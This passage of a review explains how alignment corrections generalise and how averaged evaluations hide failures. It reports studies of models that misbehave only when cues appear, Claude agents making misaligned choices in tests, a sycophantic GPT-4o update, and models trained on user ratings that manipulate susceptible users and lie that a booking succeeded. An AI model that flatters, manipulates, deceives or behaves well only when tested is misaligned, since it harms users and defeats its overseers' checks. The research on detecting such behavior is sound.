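Harmless data of the same kind as the harmful data did not remove the problem either. In another experiment, all the training examples were recipes, and 20% were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a question mentioned a fishing trip instead of a road trip. Because none of the harmless recipes contained fish, they ruled out a link between harmful answers and recipes in general, but not a link with fish.

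Correcting the model afterward worked better than training on mixed data. Dubiński and colleagues took GPT-4o models trained only on insecure code and fine-tuned them on up to 10,000 harmless conversations. The misalignment rate on the standard questions fell almost to zero. With the Python formatting, it fell to 0.41%, about ten times the rate without the formatting but only around ten misaligned answers out of 2,400. GPT-4o without any of this fine-tuning gave none. The gap between the two formats remained after the correction, but it was far smaller than with mixed data.

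#### A partial benefit from the model's own answers

Training a model on its own answers can weaken such conditional behavior. Dubiński and colleagues tested this with *inoculation prompting*, in which the training prompt asks for the bad behavior so that the model is less likely to show it when not asked. Their prompt told GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions with obvious errors and everything else truthfully. They trained GPT-4.1 on wrong answers that either it or Qwen3-32B had written under this prompt.

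The trained models then answered the eight open questions under the same prompt. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after training on its own answers and 21.6% after training on Qwen's. Under a harmless variation of the prompt, or one asking for *right* answers, training on its own answers caused no misalignment. DeepSeek-V3.1 also benefited substantially from training on its own answers, but Qwen3-32B did not.

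In another test, conditional misalignment was greater when the training answers were less probable under the original model. This fits Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that training answers closer to the original model caused less forgetting. However, these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, and on-policy reinforcement learning might work differently.

### Why a fix stays narrow

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for Claude 4's behavior. The behavior might have spread from other training, safety training might have accidentally rewarded it, or safety training might not have covered the relevant situations. They favor the third explanation and suggest that the model falls back on its pretraining, including science fiction about hostile AIs, where safety training provides no guidance. In one of their tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario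 had a name other than Claude, as one would expect if the model were continuing a story about another AI.

The main evidence that inadequate safety data caused the problem is that better safety data fixed much of it and further reinforcement learning did not bring it back. But the extra data might have worked without addressing the original cause, by suppressing behavior that another part of training had encouraged.

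In a more direct test, Kutasov and colleagues took reinforcement learning tasks in which a user makes a harmful request in a chat, and added tool descriptions and more varied instructions from the system's operator. The users' requests stayed the same, and the tools were never useful. Mixing the modified tasks with the originals made behavior on the agent tests improve faster. The gain was small but statistically significant, and it suggests that the model had partly tied its good behavior to prompts that look like simple chats. Because the tools and instructions changed together, it isn't clear which mattered more.

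Training on 10,000 transcripts from nearly the same setting removed only a third of the misaligned choices, which a gap in coverage can't explain. The model may have had little to learn from these transcripts. Kutasov and colleagues describe their answers as on-policy, and Sonnet 4 already made the safe choice 78% of the time, so many of the transcripts probably resembled what it would have written anyway. On-policy data limits side effects, and it may limit a correction for the same reason. The answers with ethical reasoning differed more from the model's usual ones.

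Dubiński and colleagues suggest another explanation for conditional misalignment, in which fine-tuning both shifts a model's behavior everywhere and teaches it to behave differently when certain cues appear. Training on harmless conversations works against the general shift, but if none of them contain the cue, it does not directly correct how the model behaves when the cue appears. In the mixture experiment, a model that behaves well in chats and badly in code fits all the training data, and adding more chats of the same kind would not change that.

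The cues that models learn are also hard to predict. One experiment trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched details of Hitler's life, using an inoculation prompt that instructed it to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Without the prompt, most of the trained models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler. But when instructed *never* to adopt unexpected characters, the models again made the claim in a substantial share of answers. They had apparently tied the behavior partly to the prompt's wording, not only its meaning.

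### Teaching reasons

If several rules fit the same corrections, explaining the reasons for the corrections could help a model choose the intended rule, much as marking the evidence does for classifiers. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, tested this by training language models on AI-written documents before fine-tuning them on examples. One set of documents explained a liking for certain cheeses by a preference for affordable things, and another by a preference for American things. Two copies of Llama 3.1-8B were trained on one set each, and both were then fine-tuned on the same conversations about cheese. The first came to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second endorsed more pro-American positions on politics and culture.

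Li and colleagues then used documents about a set of principles for AI behavior, including why fear of being shut down can distort judgment. The examples were single-turn conversations, and the tests placed the model in an agent role like the one in the Claude experiments. The table shows the percentage of misaligned choices.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before either method | 68 | 54 |
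| Conversations with step-by-step reasoning | 48 | 14 |
| Documents, then conversations | 5 | 7 |

For Qwen3-32B, the advantage disappeared with enough data. With up to 80,000 conversations that included reasoning, the rate approached zero with or without the documents.

More detailed rules also helped. Li and colleagues wrote three versions of a document with the same five rules: the rules alone, the rules with reasons, and the rules with many subrules. The last two were equally long. Reasons and subrules both reduced misalignment, so part of the benefit of a fuller document comes from covering more cases. Reasons worked better against one error, in which the model reinterprets a safety rule to justify a harmful act. In Qwen2.5-32B, the frequency of this error fell from 20% with the plain rules to 12% with subrules and 2% with reasons.

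The Google DeepMind team's work on Gemini 3 Flash independently supports using advice conversations. After training on single-turn conversations, the model improved on four quite different tests, with gains ranging from mild to significant. In one test, it plays a therapist whose client tries over many turns to make it endorse a delusion. In another, an automated auditor tries for five turns to make it abandon a trait. Training on documents helped on most of the tests, but early versions of the model could list the desired traits without showing them in conversation.

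#### Where the documents failed

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) shows that later examples can easily override principles learned from documents. Models assigned crews to trading ships in an invented world. Some were first trained on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fairness rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who minimize cost. Both groups were then trained on 8,192 assignments in which both approaches lead to the same crew.

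When the approaches later conflicted, GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter 90% of the time if it had read about the charter. The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning but replaced 164 of the assignments (2%) with ones where cost overrode the charter. After this, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time, though in conversation it still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

The effect of the 2% is less surprising given that the other 98% of assignments fit both approaches equally well, so every assignment that distinguished between them favored cost. But a batch of human feedback could easily contain that many conflicting examples, since annotators disagree. Even when Baines and colleagues included equal numbers of examples favoring each approach, models followed the approach from their documents less consistently.

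Rules that appeared only in the documents carried over weakly. In another experiment, the fine-tuning examples required only five of the charter's seven clauses. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 53% of the time after reading about the charter, compared with 19% after reading unrelated text. For Gemma-3-27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains shrank when the researchers removed worked examples of those two clauses from the documents and left only descriptions, so much of what looks like learning from principles may be learning from examples in the documents.

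An earlier OpenAI experiment, reported in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), was also discouraging. OpenAI trained a model similar to o4-mini on either 230,000 documents about AIs that choose well or the same number about AIs that choose badly. The two resulting models differed on multiple-choice questions close to the documents, but on agent tests both did about as well as a model trained on neither set.

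These results can be reconciled with Anthropic's. In the OpenAI experiment, later training covered mathematics, programming and reasoning but not safety, and the documents were stories about choices, not a full set of principles. In the Claude experiments, the benefits of documents about the constitution lasted through reinforcement learning that targeted harmful behavior. Documents seem to help most when later examples are consistent with them and leave some choice open. They are a poor substitute for examples of the behavior that matters, and a small amount of contrary evidence can undo their effect.

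### Predicting how far a correction will spread

Developers would like to know a correction's reach before training. Its description is a poor guide, according to Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*. They trained four base models on one value at a time, such as a particular form of honesty or care, and measured how this changed the models' support for 66 values. If a is how often the original model acts on some other value and a′ is how often the trained one does, the spread is

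G = (a′ − a)/(1 − a) if a′ ≥ a, and (a′ − a)/a if a′ < a

A rise from 60% to 80% gives G = 0.5, because training closed half the remaining gap. A fall from 60% to 30% gives −0.5.

Liu and colleagues then tried to predict G from how similar two values are. Similarity between the values' written descriptions had a rank correlation of only 0.05 with the actual spread. Similarity between the model's internal activations, when it processed answers for and against each value, reached 0.45. No measure that treats the influence between two values as equal in both directions could have exceeded about 0.89. The activation-based method can therefore warn developers of some side effects but will miss many.

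Testing after training can also miss these failures. Anthropic has applied the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. In a later assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic reports finding more severe misalignment than its pre-release audits had indicated. But it also found that biased reasoning had become less common across successive models, which it tentatively attributes to updated training environments. It has since added tests aimed directly at the behavior, including a misconfigured hacking exercise that the model cannot solve within the rules.

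## How an average hides failure in one kind of case

A test made up mostly of ordinary questions can miss conditional misalignment. An average can hide damage in the same way whenever a correction helps in common situations and hurts in rare ones. *Aggregate accuracy*, the average over all test examples, is a weighted sum:

A = Σ_g w_g a_g

Here a_g is the model's accuracy in regime g, and w_g is that regime's share of the test set.

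### One correction, two deployments

Suppose routine cases make up 95% of a test set and rare cases 5%. A correction raises accuracy on routine cases from 92% to 95% and lowers accuracy on rare cases from 70% to 40%. In percent, aggregate accuracy is

before: 0.95 × 92 + 0.05 × 70 = 90.9

after: 0.95 × 95 + 0.05 × 40 = 92.25

The average rises by 1.35 points, although the model now gets most of the rare cases wrong. If w is the share of rare cases, the average changes by 3(1 − w) − 30w points, or 3 − 33w. It stays the same when w is 1/11, or about 9%, and falls when w is larger.

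| Share of rare cases | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90.9 | 92.25 | +1.35 |
| 9.1% | 90.0 | 90.0 | 0 |
| 20% | 87.6 | 84.0 | −3.6 |
| 50% | 81.0 | 67.5 | −13.5 |

Only the mix of cases differs between rows, and the two models stay the same, so this is a subpopulation shift. A developer who tested on the first mix would release the correction, but a customer whose cases resemble the third mix would be worse off with it.

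In this example, the average hides the failure because the failing cases are few and gains elsewhere outweigh the losses. An average can also hide a failure because nobody has identified the failing cases as a group, or because the judge scores them as successes.

### Rare cases carry little weight

If accuracy on the rare cases in that example had fallen from 70% to zero, the average would have lost only 3.5 points.

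*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that looked for hip fractures in X-rays and found 98.1% of the 643 in its test set. A radiologist then sorted the fractures by location and appearance. The network found 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. These figures imply that it missed about 12 fractures in all, about 4 of them subtle, so 6% of the fractures accounted for a third of the misses. Leaving the subtle fractures out of the test would have raised the overall figure only to 98.7%. If the network had missed all the subtle fractures, it would still have found about 93% of the total.

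### Gains that cancel losses

An average can also hide common losses if enough gains offset them. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong et al., 2020) compared two large image classifiers trained on the same photographs from different random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the test images. If each network is right on a different half of those images, replacing one with the other turns 5.2% of all answers from right to wrong and corrects just as many.

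Yan and colleagues call an answer that changes from right to wrong a *negative flip*. Their negative flip rate is the number of negative flips divided by the number of test examples. The breakage rate divides by the number of originally right answers instead, which here gives 5.2/78.3, or 6.6%. Later papers use "negative flip rate" for both.

The number of correct answers that an update breaks can change a lot while accuracy barely changes. When Yan and colleagues retrained a smaller network in the ordinary way, 6.4% of answers flipped from right to wrong. They then added a loss that kept the new network's outputs close to the old one's, especially on images that the old one had classified correctly. These flips fell to 2.4%, while accuracy went from 69.7% to 69.5%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would slightly prefer the first update, which broke almost three times as many answers.

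#### Why broken answers matter to users

People who use a model regularly learn where they can trust it. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical doctor who uses a system that predicts whether patients will return to the hospital. The system is 95% accurate, and the doctor has learned to rely on it for elderly patients. An update raises accuracy to 98% but introduces errors for elderly patients, whose predictions the doctor no longer checks.

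The test of this idea was a game in which crowd workers decided whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI. Accepting right advice earned 4 cents, accepting wrong advice cost 16 cents, and working out the answer without the AI earned nothing. The AI began at 80% accuracy, and its errors followed a simple rule, such as failing on every blue square.

A worker who has learned the rule accepts the advice on the other 80% of objects and earns an average of 3.2 cents per object. Suppose an update raises accuracy to 85%, but all of the updated model's errors fall on objects where the worker accepts the advice. If the worker doesn't change strategy, the average drops to 0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16, or 0.2 cents.

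In the experiment, the AI's accuracy rose from 80% to 85% halfway through. Workers earned more if the update introduced no new errors, but if it did, they earned less than they would have with the old AI, because they had to learn a new rule for when the AI erred. Real systems' errors seldom follow such simple rules, so real users may know less about where to trust a model and have less to lose from an update.

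Bansal and colleagues also trained classifiers on 200 labeled examples and then on 5,000, for tasks such as predicting deaths in the hospital. Performance improved in all six comparisons, but between 24% and 60% of the previously correct answers became wrong.

#### Updates to language models

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) measured breakage between successive versions of open language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The table shows some of the results.

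| Update | Test | Change in accuracy | Formerly right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 → Qwen3 | MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | +2.1 points | 365 of 1,245 (29.3%) |
| Qwen2.5 → Qwen3 | GSM8K (school mathematics) | +3.1 points | 31 of 1,196 (2.6%) |
| Llama 3 → Llama 3.1 | MATH (harder mathematics) | +23.6 points | 228 of 1,139 (20.0%) |
| Gemma 1.1 → Gemma 2 | MBPP (programming) | +15.0 points | 24 of 186 (12.9%) |

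The two Qwen updates look about equally good by accuracy, but the share of right answers lost is eleven times as high on MMLU-Pro as on GSM8K. Luck explains part of the difference. Qwen2.5 got about 42% of the MMLU-Pro questions right. If it guessed among ten options whenever it didn't know the answer, about 195 of its right answers were lucky, and losing nearly all of those would account for almost half of the 365 it lost. Consistent with this, Sheng and Lu found that the answers lost on multiple-choice tests were mostly ones the old model had little confidence in, though this was less true in mathematics and programming.

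Lucky guesses and random differences between training runs produce broken answers throughout the test set. These annoy users, but they aren't a failure in one kind of case. Distinguishing scattered losses from concentrated ones requires checking which answers broke, because the breakage rate alone doesn't show where the losses fall.

These updates also changed the pretraining data and much else besides human feedback, so they don't show the effect of corrections alone. But researchers now use negative flips to measure damage from preference tuning too, according to *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026).

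Counting negative flips, the answers that an update turns from right to wrong, misses some changes that users notice. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) argues that replacing one wrong answer with another also matters, because users may have learned to work around the old mistake. The paper studies updates in which developers replace a base model and retrain the small add-on that adapts it to a task. The researchers then trained the add-on further to stay close to the old model where the new one was wrong, which cut negative flips by up to 40%.

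### Failures that nobody labeled

Developers can compute accuracy for a regime only if they know which examples belong to it. Medical datasets often have a single label for a disease that takes several forms, and a model may do much worse on one form than on another. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this problem *hidden stratification*.

Their clearest example is pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space around a lung. Doctors treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain, which shows up on X-rays. A radiologist reviewing a widely copied model's mistakes noticed that many of the cases it missed had no drain, and then labeled every pneumothorax case in the test set by whether it had one. Performance here is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that the model ranks a random case of the disease above a random image without it.

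| Pneumothorax cases | AUC |
|---|---|
| All | 0.87 |
| With a chest drain | 0.94 |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 |

Drains appeared in 80% of the cases, so the overall score mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already treated. The model did worst on untreated patients, whose condition can be life-threatening and for whom a warning would be most useful. (The overall AUC is lower than an 80:20 average of the other two, which would be about 0.91, so the three figures presumably don't cover exactly the same images.)

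Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined finished models and did not study corrections, but a correction could easily make this problem worse. If developers added more labeled X-rays from the same source, about four in five of the new pneumothorax cases would also have drains. The overall score could then rise because the model had become better at spotting drains.

Existing hospital records may not reveal such groups. Developers can compare results by age or sex, but *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that this misses failures caused by unrecorded properties of the image itself. Group DRO has the same limitation because it needs group labels, and *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that the failures that matter to doctors don't always correspond to the records developers have.

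Automatic searches for hidden groups work only some of the time. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues clustered the pneumothorax cases by the model's internal representations, 17% of the images in a cluster with many errors had drains, compared with 84% in a cluster with few. On X-rays of bones and joints, the same method barely separated the subclasses that a radiologist had identified. One likely reason is that a network learns during training to ignore differences that don't help it predict the label. Images that differ only in those ways may end up in the same cluster, even if the model does badly on some of them.

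### A judge with the model's blind spot

So far the accuracies a_g have been correct, and the problem has come from combining them. If the judge can't recognize a certain kind of failure, the accuracies are wrong, and reporting each regime separately doesn't fix them.

Karouzos and colleagues suspected this when models trained on their engineering forum did about as well on their cooking forum. So they scored the cooking answers again and told the judge to penalize answers in the wrong style for the forum. The table gives Llama-3.1-8B's win rates on cooking questions, in percent.

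| Training | General judge | Domain-aware judge | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on engineering | 60.08 | 57.06 | −3.02 |
| SFT on cooking | 64.94 | 61.45 | −3.49 |
| SFT on engineering, then DPO on engineering | 61.45 | 57.62 | −3.83 |
| SFT on both, then DPO on engineering | 58.80 | 60.94 | +2.14 |
| SFT and DPO on AI-made cooking data | 75.52 | 79.00 | +3.48 |

The new instructions lowered the scores of the models trained only on engineering by 3 to 4 points. They also reversed the ranking of two models, so a developer choosing between them would pick a different one depending on the judge's instructions. DPO after SFT on engineering alone scored 2.7 points higher than DPO after SFT on both forums under the general judge, but 3.3 points lower under the domain-aware judge.

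Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the general judge had missed answers with an engineer's approach to cooking. That can't be the whole explanation, because the model trained only on cooking answers also lost 3.5 points. In their main example, a model trained on engineering answers was asked why cooks put vegetables under a roasting turkey, and it wrote at length about dripping fat, smoke and oven fires. This example is also ambiguous, because the person asking had already suggested that the vegetables might stop the fat from burning.

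When the researchers checked the general judge against people, it agreed with individual annotators on 62% to 80% of the comparisons, about as often as the annotators agreed with one another. However, the annotators were not required to have expertise in cooking or engineering, and they answered the same general question as the judge about which response was more helpful, so they may have overlooked the same faults. Agreement between a judge and a person is evidence of accuracy only for faults that the person would notice.

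### Training on user ratings

When a company trains a model on users' ratings and then uses similar ratings to judge whether it has improved, any weakness in the ratings affects both training and evaluation. This seems to have happened with an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in ChatGPT on April 24 and 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on April 28.

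OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behavior felt slightly off. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, so the results didn't support the testers' impression, and the company released the update.

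The user trial was a poor check on this change because it relied partly on the same kind of ratings as the new reward, and people often like agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also admits that it focused too much on short-term feedback. A user who enjoys hearing that a rash plan is brilliant may rate the answer highly and regret it a month later.

The evaluations may also have given too little weight to conversations in which people seek deeply personal advice. OpenAI reports that people had begun to use ChatGPT for such advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. But it published no scores by type of conversation, so we can't tell how much of the harm occurred in these ones. Its account of the causes is also its own early assessment, not the result of an experiment that removed one change at a time.

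A fix for sycophancy can raise a model's average accuracy while making it much worse at using evidence to correct its wrong answers. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) separates two reasons a model might change its answer. It may abandon a right answer because the user objects without giving new information, or it may correct a wrong answer because the user supplies relevant evidence. Suppose a model is right at first on 80% of questions. Before the fix, it abandons 20% of its right answers and corrects 70% of its wrong ones, so it ends up right on 78% of all questions (64% + 14%). After the fix, it abandons only 5% of its right answers but corrects only 30% of its wrong ones, so it ends up right on 82% (76% + 6%).

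#### Targeting a few susceptible users

Training on ratings can also teach a model to treat some people differently from others. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, users talked to the model as if to a therapist about urges such as taking drugs or becoming violent. Most users rated sound advice highly. A minority, whose background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, gave high ratings when the model encouraged their urges.

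When only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognize them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. If it harmed every susceptible user and nobody else, 98% of conversations in a representative sample would still be harmless, and a test that included no susceptible users would detect no harm.

Williams and colleagues checked the trained models on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. The scores often didn't change even when every user in training was susceptible, and when only 2% of users were, the scores were no different from the original model's. This resembles conditional misalignment, but here the cue is a trait of the user, and nobody deliberately put harmful examples into the training data.

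Mixing standard safety data into training made the benchmarks even less informative, because the model looked safer on them but was still about as harmful in the therapy conversations. Filtering out training conversations that another AI model judged harmful worked better, though not always. In a different setting, where a booking tool failed, the model trained without the filter lied that the booking had succeeded. With the filter, the model stopped lying and instead tried to talk users out of the trip, which the filter was less likely to catch.

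No real person took part in these experiments, and the cues that marked susceptible users were probably clearer than those in ordinary conversations. But the main result held when the descriptions did not call the users gullible, and training on such ratings also made larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, behave harmfully. A model can treat a group differently without a label for it if some cue predicts which answers the group will reward, and the developer may not know what that cue is.

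### When an average is the right measure

None of this makes averages wrong in principle. A developer has to choose one model for everyone, and almost any correction makes something worse. If the weights reflect how often each regime occurs in use and how much its errors cost, the average is the sensible thing to optimize. The expected cost per input is

C = Σ_g p_g c_g (1 − a_g)

where p_g is the regime's share of actual use and c_g is the cost of an error there.

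In the opening example, the correction reduces errors on routine cases from 76 to 47.5 per 1,000 inputs but raises errors on rare cases from 15 to 30. It prevents 28.5 routine errors and adds 15 rare ones, so it is worthwhile if an error on a rare case does less than 1.9 times as much harm as one on a routine case. That may well be true for a model that recommends films, but it may not be for one that reads X-rays, where the rare cases might be the emergencies.

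A developer who judged the correction by worst-group accuracy would reject it in both settings, because that measure doesn't account for how common each kind of case is or how much harm its errors do. That can be a mistake. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that a model for detecting abnormal bones and joints had an AUC of 0.91 overall but only 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. They considered the gap unlikely to matter to patients, since the disease is rarely an important or unexpected finding. It would make little sense to give up accuracy on fractures to close that gap.

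The conditions are hard to meet. Nobody can assign a weight to a group that nobody has identified, and correct weights don't help if the judge scores failures as successes. The mix of uses also changes after release, as OpenAI found with personal advice. The harm an error does can change too. In the example of the doctor, a new error on an elderly patient is more dangerous than an old one because the doctor has stopped checking those predictions. The harm depends on how the previous model behaved, which no average of the new model's accuracy takes into account.

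An average also combines different people's gains and losses. Suppose a model pleases 98% of its users slightly more and encourages the other 2% to harm themselves. Developers could assign a weight to each outcome and compare the totals, but better measurement won't settle the moral question of whether many small pleasures can make up for serious harm to a few people.

Even with agreed weights for each kind of error, a test set that mirrors actual use may contain too few of the cases where errors matter most. Suppose an error on a rare case counts ten times as much as one on a routine case. In a test of 1,000 examples, the corrected model's 30 errors on rare cases then account for 300 of the 347.5 units of total weighted error. But the test includes only 50 rare cases, so the standard error of the model's accuracy on them is about 7 percentage points.

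## Test designs that reveal the trade-off

A random sample of ordinary use contains few of the cases where a correction is likely to do damage. Developers can look for the damage by saving a copy of the model before they correct it and running both versions on tests designed to reveal it. No single test design finds all the damage, but several designs can use the same two models and many of the same test items.

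### The same model before and after

The basic design tests the model before and after correction on one ID test set and several OOD test sets. The comparison uses an earlier copy of the same model because any other model would differ in more than the correction. It uses several OOD sets because a correction that helps on one may not help on another, as Boglioni and colleagues found. Janiak and colleagues tuned copies of one LLaMA-7B model with different preference methods and scored them on one ID set and three OOD sets of harmless requests. The methods had about the same factual accuracy in-distribution, and DPO and KTO did better than the others only on the OOD sets.

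A before-and-after difference doesn't show which part of the training caused it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Jerry Kaplan, 2026) addresses this with a matched control. The study fine-tuned two open models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and trained another copy of each model only on correct answers to the same questions. For Llama 3.1 8B, the copy trained on correct answers had a refusal rate on harmful requests 19 points lower than the original model's, so a before-and-after comparison alone would have overstated the effect of the harmful advice. Although this study introduced harmful behavior instead of correcting it, the same design applies to corrections. The matching control is then a copy trained for just as long on similar examples that don't contain the corrected behavior.

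Kaplan also ran a *null test*, in which each model answered every question twice. Two samples from one model should differ only by chance. On questions about whether a model seeks more access or resources than its task needs, the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, the number expected by chance. Without this check, a tester can't tell a small effect from noise.

Results also vary randomly between training runs. When Koh and colleagues trained the same tumor-detecting network several times, its accuracy at the unseen hospital averaged 70.3%, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points. A researcher who claims that a correction method helps therefore has to repeat the training, though a developer deciding whether to release one corrected model needs only that model's scores.

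### Counting repairs and breakages

For every test item, testers record whether each version was right, then count the repairs and breakages, which accuracy alone can hide.

Counts of answers that change after a correction include some that would have changed anyway. If two runs of the old model differ on 4% of items, a correction that changes 5% has probably had very little effect, so reports should include the difference between two such runs alongside the counts. The counts also don't distinguish between kinds of new errors. Someone has to read a sample of them to learn whether they share a cause, and whether the answers are wrong or just in a format the grader rejects.

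### Results by regime

In one design, testers list the regimes before seeing any results, label each item with its regime, and report the accuracy and number of items for each regime. In Kaplan's preliminary run, the overall score across seven kinds of behavior did not change, although the scores for two of them clearly did.

Models need separate scores for combinations of regimes. In the satellite-image task of Koh and colleagues, the differences between world regions appeared only when the test images also came from later years than the training images, so testing regions and years separately would have missed them.

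The lowest score across regimes usually understates the model's accuracy in that regime, because the scores are noisy. If a model's true accuracy is 90% in each of 20 regimes, and each regime has 100 test items, the lowest score will average about 84%. Testers should re-test the apparent worst regime on fresh items before acting on its score. They should also report the largest fall in accuracy, since a regime can drop from 92% to 80% without becoming the worst. Like the other designs, this one can't cover a regime that nobody listed.

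### Pairs that differ in one cue

To find out whether a correction depends on some feature of the correction data, testers take prompts like those in the data and write a second version of each that changes only that feature. Both models answer both versions. The quantity of interest is a difference between differences:

dependence on the cue = (after − before, original prompts) − (after − before, altered prompts)

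If accuracy rises from 70% to 94% on the original prompts but only from 70% to 73% on the altered ones, 21 points of the 24-point gain depend on the cue.

The cue can also be a model setting. Qwen3.5-9B, one of Kaplan's models, can either write out its reasoning before answering or answer immediately. After training on data in which 75% of the answers were harmful, the model was tested on the self-interest questions. When it reasoned first, it gave acceptable answers about as often as the control copy. With reasoning switched off, the same model did so 30 percentage points less often.

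Features that every correction example shares, such as language, length, format or the absence of tools, are good candidates for testing. Dubiński and colleagues found the effect of Python formatting this way. The design can't detect the effects of cues that no one thinks to vary, and an altered prompt can be so artificial that the result hardly matters in practice.

### Test sets on both sides of the scope

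A test of a correction's scope needs three sets of prompts: prompts inside the intended scope that look unlike the correction examples, prompts just outside it that look like those examples, and unrelated prompts. Failures in the first set measure under-reach, and new errors in the other two measure over-reach.

These scores have to be kept separate, and whoever assigns them has to be checked on each one. Janiak and colleagues found that their AI judge agreed with expert annotators on 98.4% of safety judgments but on 84.8% of judgments about whether a refusal offered a useful alternative. A change of a few points is therefore harder to trust in the second score than in the first.

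It helps if different people write the corrections and the test prompts, because an author who overlooked a situation once will probably overlook it again.

### Curves over training and correction strength

Testing several checkpoints shows whether OOD accuracy peaked and then fell during training, and training copies on different amounts of correction data shows how much data starts to lower it. A comparison of only two models can miss both. Kaplan varied the share of harmful answers while keeping the questions and the amount of training fixed. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of acceptable answers to the self-interest questions, relative to the copy trained only on correct advice.

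| Share of harmful answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |

With reasoning on, the curve suggests that the model resists harmful data until almost all of the data are harmful. The second curve shows that, without reasoning, its behavior shifted steadily from the start. Testing only one training mixture or one reasoning setting would have missed this. However, producing curves requires more training and testing, and makes it tempting for developers to pick whichever point looks best.

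### Choosing a checkpoint

Developers usually keep the checkpoint with the best score on held-out ID data. If OOD accuracy peaks early while ID accuracy keeps rising, as Jin and colleagues found, they discard the checkpoint with the best OOD accuracy. Teney and colleagues saw the same conflict between ID and OOD accuracy across training epochs on scientific abstracts and waterbirds.

ID scores also don't help predict OOD accuracy once they are all nearly perfect. *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks* (2022) describes networks that learn to carry out standard algorithms. Some of these networks had the same ID accuracy, 99.5%, but their OOD accuracies ranged from around 60% to around 80%. In another case, OOD accuracy rose from about 30% to above 90% after ID accuracy was almost perfect, so stopping training when ID accuracy plateaued would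 have missed this gain.

If a checkpoint is kept because it has the best score on the OOD test set, that score is partly luck, and the set can no longer give an unbiased estimate of the model's accuracy. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured how much luck contributes. For each of 75 training runs on mathematics or common-sense questions, they split the test items in half, picked the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on one half, and compared it with the final checkpoint. The picked checkpoint was 1.33 points better on the half used to pick it and 0.05 points better on the other half. Their test items were not chosen to be OOD, but picking the highest of several noisy scores tends to overstate accuracy on any test set.

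#### A three-way split

Developers can fix this by dividing the data by *source* into three parts for training, validation and the final test. In the wildlife task of Koh and colleagues, each part contains photographs from a different set of cameras, so the validation shift is similar to the test shift but not identical. Developers also hold back some photographs from the training cameras to measure ID accuracy. They use the validation data to choose the checkpoint and all settings, and record these choices before running the test.

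Evidence on whether OOD validation picks better models is mixed. Koh and colleagues found that it gave OOD accuracy at least as good as ID validation did, but they also cite Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who found the opposite on DomainBed, another collection of shifted datasets. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) also found ID validation better. Models picked by ID validation fell 9.26 points short of the best available model on average, compared with 9.97 points for OOD validation. Neither rule did well, and the OOD validation set contained only one unfamiliar combination of attributes. Koh and colleagues suggest that the number of sources may matter, since their datasets tend to have many more than DomainBed's. Validating on one unusual source mostly measures how well a model suits that source.

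The final checkpoint is a useful baseline for any rule for selecting checkpoints. When Chang and colleagues raised the number of validation examples from 32 to about 310 on mathematics, the chosen checkpoints improved by 0.32 points. Choosing by the accuracy of written answers beat choosing by validation loss by 0.71 points, but it beat always keeping the last checkpoint, which requires no validation data, by only 0.01 points.

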